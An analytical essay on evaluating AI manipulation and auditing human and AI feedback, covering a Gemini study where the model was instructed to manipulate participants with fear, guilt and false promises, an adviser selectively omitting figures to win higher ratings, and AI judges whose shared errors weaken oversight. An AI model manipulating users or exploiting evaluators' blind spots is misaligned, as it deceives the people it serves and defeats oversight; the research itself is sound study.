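Google DeepMind researchers have tested for manipulation without a complete definition of it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This is close to the bypassing account and has the same problems. The researchers measure the tactics a model uses separately from the effects on people.

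Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of them then read cards arguing for one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The model was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus for a cause.

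An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

The effects did not follow the same pattern:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions.
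- On investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing leanings than the other version. It was not significantly better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus.
- On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards or the other version. The version without those instructions strengthened opinions *less* often than the cards.

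People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned other people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The results are good evidence that counting tactics is a poor way to predict their effects. But the measure of effects doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice, because a person persuaded by a sound argument counts the same as one persuaded by a false promise. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy". They also invented the funds and supplements, so nobody could check later whether participants had chosen badly.

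People made the judgements that the definition leaves open. The researchers picked the eight tactics after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Crowd workers, experts and the researchers labelled examples to check the AI judge, which in effect meant deciding when a warning becomes an appeal to fear. Anyone who uses the results must decide which changes of belief are harmful. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar decision to regulators and courts, because it prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

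### Written rules for AI systems

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, released in January 2026, tells its Claude models to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant". It forbids bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It describes manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition relies on a value judgement about which means are illegitimate.

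The rules on honesty come very close to Armstrong's problem. They forbid creating a false impression through selective emphasis or deceptive framing, even with true statements. But they also give the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity that wasn't available at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. Claude is choosing what to emphasise, and the rules permit this because the aim is to be compassionate without deceiving.

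A patient with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear the odds of a treatment succeeding, and Claude may need to find out gently what she wants to know. An approval model that marked down every response that left out the odds would penalise this approach, so someone has to judge when an omission is kind and when it misleads.

OpenAI leaves more of these decisions to the user. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, organises the company's rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may ask for a particular slant, but the model shouldn't infer one merely from what it thinks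 they want to hear. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the examples. A user who has said he is a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless he has asked for a partisan view. Another user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he does. It can do this without deciding whether the resolution or the craving reflects his real self, but it still has to judge when to ask, because it should order cupcakes for his child's class without asking.

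Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The lung operation is a difficult case. An adviser that hides the five-year figures to get a higher rating plainly breaks Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis, but one that gives every figure in both wordings must still put either the early risk or the later benefit first. The adviser could ask the patient which order she prefers. Otherwise, a rater or developer has to judge whether the order was fair, and that judgement may depend on how the question was presented.

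## The regress in auditing feedback for framing

A developer might ask reviewers whether the adviser was fair to put the five-year benefit of surgery before the early risk. But the reviewers read her question in some wording, after some other question and on some screen. If presentation can sway the people who rate answers, it can also sway the people who check the ratings. This leads to an infinite regress:

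1. Any recorded rating may contain contamination from a frame.
2. To find it, an audit has to judge which differences between two versions of an answer are reasons and which are frames.
3. People make that judgement in reply to a question, and every question has a wording, an order and a setting.
4. The audit's judgement may therefore contain contamination too.
5. Finding that contamination takes another audit, which faces the same difficulty.
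6. So no audit in the series can establish that the ratings are clean, unless something other than a further audit supports it.

A small change in the question could alter the verdict in step 2. A reviewer asked whether replacing "90 of 100 survive" with "10 of 100 die" changes the medical facts will probably call the difference a frame, but she might call it a reason if asked whether it could matter to a frightened patient. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that such judgements are unstable. In one study, changing the order of questions changed how people judged their own values. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about risk was rational, and some switched sides after hearing an argument.

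Audits can be useful despite the regress. Step 4 is only the claim that an audit may be contaminated, and a slightly biased audit can still improve a badly biased rating. But audits alone can't guarantee the developer that the ratings are unbiased.

### Desires about desires

Philosophers met a similar regress when they tried to explain free will. In an essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. A second-order volition is Frankfurt's term for a preference about which desire should move us to act, and he thinks only beings with such volitions are persons.

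A rater who learns that the survival wording raised her score might likewise wish that it hadn't. That wish is a small audit of her own rating. But she could then ask whether she wants to have the wish, and Frankfurt accepts that there is no theoretical limit to such questions. He thinks she can stop without being arbitrary, because a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further questions to ask.

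In an essay in the same book, Gary Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them special authority, and someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions too. He calls it arbitrary to refuse to go on to higher-order desires.

Watson seems right, and his objection applies to audits. A reviewer's verdict that the wording shouldn't count is one more verdict, and it doesn't outrank the rater's score merely because it is about that score. It needs some other basis for its authority, such as the reviewer having read both wordings when the rater read only one.

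According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This may help explain which motives are a person's own, but it is a poor test for framing, because a rater who has never seen the mortality wording feels no restlessness about her rating of 8.

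Watson starts instead from what people value, by which he means the aims and principles they would defend in a cool and honest moment. These judgements are about what to do, so they don't need a series of desires about desires. But Watson notes that a passing desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts, and he concedes that brainwashing is a problem for his theory as well as Frankfurt's. Framing may also still affect a calm rater, who has read the figures in one wording or another.

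Christiano considered a regress of this sort under the heading "Turtles all the way down?" If Arthur, his approval-directed agent, chooses every internal step by predicting Hugh's approval, then he must choose the steps of that prediction the same way. Christiano replies that this stops making sense for low-level steps. A computer moves data between two registers because that is the next instruction, and working out whether Hugh would approve would itself involve moving data. The programmer may have chosen the instructions because they lead to actions Hugh approves of, but the computer can run them without predicting his approval.

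This explains how an agent can act without an endless series of checks. An audit can likewise end with a program that follows its instructions. But whoever chose those instructions did so under some frame, so it is still unclear whether they chose well.

### Why more ratings don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot work out a rater's values and errors from her ratings alone, however many ratings it has. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Their result holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

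Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour. To make any given one fit, we need only pair it with a planner that produces the behaviour we observed regardless of what the person wants. Our rater's scores of 8 and 6 for the lung operation, for example, have at least four explanations:

| What the rater really thinks | Her error | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|
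| The operation deserves 8 | Mortality wording takes off 2 points | 8 | 6 |
| The operation deserves 6 | Survival wording adds 2 points | 8 | 6 |
| The advice deserves 8 in one wording and 6 in the other | None | 8 | 6 |
| The advice deserves 2 in one wording and 4 in the other | She reports 10 minus her real score | 8 | 6 |

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this preference doesn't help us infer what a person wants from her behaviour. Three of the simplest explanations are that she wants exactly what she does and makes no mistakes, that she wants nothing and just behaves this way, and that she wants the opposite of everything she does. Each needs a program only slightly longer than a description of her behaviour.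 Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't even distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, since someone could invent a language that describes the sensible explanation in one symbol. The researchers also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

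An ordinary approval model in effect assumes that the rater makes no systematic mistakes. It fits her ratings well, including the effect of wording on them.

To do better, developers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which say what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. We make such assumptions whenever we call someone irrational, and we often agree with each other. Researchers have tried several:

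- **Near-rationality.** A model can start by assuming that people choose well apart from random error, then adjust to fit their systematic mistakes.
- **Accurate beliefs.** *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rational expectations as a strong assumption of this kind. Economists use the term for beliefs that match the real odds. It would be a bad assumption for raters who misread the survival figures.
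- **The process inside the person.** Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose and wants to please him. We could tell which by reading her algorithm, provided we knew what its symbols meant.

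Experiments help with some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial and error which option pays off. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and he notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. He will act as if it succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only his choices can't tell him from an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often.

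The observer could then force the option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. But this test can miss a fixed bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure will see the same run of failures as the unbiased user and react the same way.

Rewording the lung recommendation is also an intervention, and it shows that wording moves the rater's score by 2 points. But the first two rows of the table both predict this result, so it doesn't distinguish between them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that if two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies on the records alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long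 the records are.

### Auditing for ever

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace the general problem to the ancient sceptic Agrippa. Their example is someone who believes there is a snake under the bed because a neighbour said so. The neighbour relied on the police, who relied on the director of the zoo. Anyone who tries to support every reason with another must go on without end, stop somewhere or argue in a circle.

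Going on without end is less hopeless than it sounds. In an invented example, the survival wording adds 17 points to a rating, and each audit removes 60% of the remaining bias but adds 3 points of its own. If $b_n$ is the bias after $n$ audits, then

$$b_{n+1}=0.4\,b_n+3$$

The bias falls from 17 to 9.8, then 6.9, then 5.8, and approaches 5. At that level, each audit removes 3 points and adds 3. In general, the limit is the amount added divided by the share removed, here 3/0.6. The bias can therefore converge to a level above zero even if the audits never end.

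Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe a similar effect in chains where each reason makes the next only probable. The first reason matters less as the chain grows. In the example, about 1% of the original 17 points is left after five audits, so almost all the remaining bias comes from the audits themselves.

Audits can also make ratings worse. A rating that starts with 2 points of bias would rise towards 5. If each audit removed only 20% of the bias and added 6 points, the bias would approach 30 points, and the developer would have done better not to audit the ratings.

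She needs to know both rates, but she sees only scores. Suppose the recorded score starts at 78 and successive audits bring it to 70.8, 67.9 and 66.8, on its way to 66. From the first audit alone, she can't tell whether it removed 10.2 points of bias and added 3, or removed 7.2 and added nothing. The longer series gives her the 60%, if she assumes that both rates stay constant, because each change is 60% smaller than the last. It still doesn't give her the amount added:

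| Score the advice deserves | Bias at the start | Added by each audit | Bias in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| 66 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 78 | 0 | −7.2 | −12 |

All three rows produce the same scores. In the last row, the rater was right to begin with and the audits introduced all the error. To rule out that case, the developer needs some independent knowledge of how good the advice is.

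### Stopping at fixed rules

The developer can write down some rules and stop there instead of auditing for ever. The rules might require that reviewers always see both wordings, that software randomises the order of answers, and that equivalent statistics receive equal scores. Anyone can read and criticise these rules, provided she fixes them before seeing the ratings.

The sceptic will ask why she stopped at these rules and not others. She chose them under some frame, and her decisive commitment to them is no better as evidence than that of Frankfurt's addict.

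But some rules are better places to stop than others. To accept the rule about random order, we need only assume that an answer isn't better for being on the left, which hardly anyone would dispute, however we worded the question. The rule about equivalent statistics requires a stronger assumption, because a reviewer might think that a frightened patient deserves the gentler wording. A developer can present each rule to people in several wordings and keep the rules whose support doesn't depend on the wording. All the wordings she tries may share a fault, so this test doesn't prove that a rule is right, but it does give her a reason to stop at one rule rather than another.

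### Adjusting rules and verdicts together

The rules can also change in response to the verdicts they produce. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method of that name, which John Rawls proposed for moral philosophy. We start with considered judgements, which we make when we are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. We look for principles that fit these judgements, then revise each in light of the other until they agree.

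A developer might begin with the rule that equivalent wordings should get equal scores. Her reviewers then insist that an answer to a frightened patient is better if it is gentle. She could overrule them, or change the rule so that raters score the medical advice and how kindly it is worded separately. If the new rule also makes sense of other cases, she has some reason to prefer it.

Knight explains that this method can end a regress by letting beliefs support one another, rather than requiring justification to run in a single line. The obvious worry is that such justification is circular. If the developer discounts low ratings of the mortality wording because she thinks the word "die" alarms people too much, and her only evidence for that is the low ratings, her theory adds no information beyond the ratings themselves.

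Norman Daniels's independence constraint rules out such cases by requiring background theories to rest on judgements other than the ones they help to justify. If we found that readers of the mortality version had added up overlapping death figures, that evidence would meet the constraint, because we can check their arithmetic without asking what they think of surgery.

Even an equilibrium that meets this constraint can be biased. If reviewers had only read outcomes described in terms of survival, their rules and verdicts might agree perfectly and still favour surgery too much. The conditions for a considered judgement don't prevent this either, because they rest on the assumption that alarm distorts judgement and calm doesn't. The method is good for finding conflicts among the rules a team already accepts, but it can't find a bias that all of those rules share.

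### Tasks with known answers

We can check the answers to some questions without asking anyone what they approve of. A pharmacist can look up a drug dose, and hospital records can show how many patients survived an operation. The developer can slip such questions in among the others, vary their wording, and see how far the ratings and audits differ from the right answers.

This gives her the standard of comparison that the endless series lacked. Suppose independent checks show that one set of ratings is 17 points too high before an audit and 9.8 afterwards, while another goes from 7 points too high to 5.8. The difference between the sets has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so the audit removes 60% of the existing bias. That would leave 6.8 of the first set's 17 points, so the audit must also have added 3 points to reach 9.8.

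The reference answers used in an audit needn't be perfect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. When they reversed between 1% and 10% of their reference answers at random, their estimate of the average correlation between judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But random mistakes are the easy case. If whoever wrote the answers had the same bias as the judges, the audit would count the judges' biased verdicts as correct.

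The sceptic can still question the hospital records, but those doubts aren't about the wording of a rating question, so they don't simply restart the original regress. A bigger problem is that developers most need approval models where no answer key exists. Records can't settle the undecided patient's trade-off or show how much kindness should count. Raters may also be harder to sway when a question has a definite answer. A developer who applies the 60% to the lung recommendation assumes that the audit works equally well there.

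### Auditors with different frames

The remaining possibility is to use auditors whose biases differ. Suppose half the auditors have read mostly about survival and add 3 points, while the other half have read mostly about deaths and subtract 3. If the two groups take turns in the earlier example, the bias ends up alternating between about 2.1 and −2.1, averaging zero, instead of settling at 5. The developer would also learn where to look for bias from disagreements between the groups.

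Agreement is harder to interpret, since auditors may agree only because they share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a check on preference ratings in which successive judges confirm that the longer answer is better. If all the judges favor length, a system that treats their verdicts as independent can assign increasing confidence to a wrong label.

To see how much this matters, suppose half of all labels are correct, and a judge confirms a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a shared bias that makes every judge confirm a wrong label 90% of the time.

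| Judges who all confirm the label | Chance it is right, if judges are independent | Chance it is right, allowing for shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 83% |

Further confirmations can't raise the last figure above 83.4%, however many there are. When shared bias makes wrong labels look as good as correct ones, asking again gives us no new information. Yang and colleagues show that a fresh label can sometimes settle the matter when inspecting the old one again can't. For the lung recommendation, the developer could stop asking reviewers whether an 8 is fair and ask someone who hasn't seen it to rate the mortality version. Tracking shared bias had a modest practical benefit in their experiments. Where repeated inspection was unreliable, it cut expected losses by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked bias and correctness separately.

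AI judges share many errors. Hossain and colleagues compared ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of instruction each. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.206, the ten judges were worth about 3.5. By the same formula, even a thousand judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five.

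More capable judges made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones increased the evidence in their votes from the equivalent of 1.88 independent judges to 3.83. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so a developer shouldn't pursue independence regardless of its effect on accuracy.

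The risk is greatest when the auditor was trained on the ratings it is supposed to check. If those ratings favour the survival wording, the approval model and the AI auditor may both learn to favour it, and the auditor will then not flag the bias. The closest test in Hossain and colleagues' study used two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only about a tenth as much as an independent one would have.

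Other studies suggest that choosing a different model may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

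A developer can't detect this from agreement alone, because models may give the same verdicts whether they reason independently or share a training history. She has to compare their errors, and to identify those errors she again needs some answers that didn't come from the judges or from the ratings used to train them.
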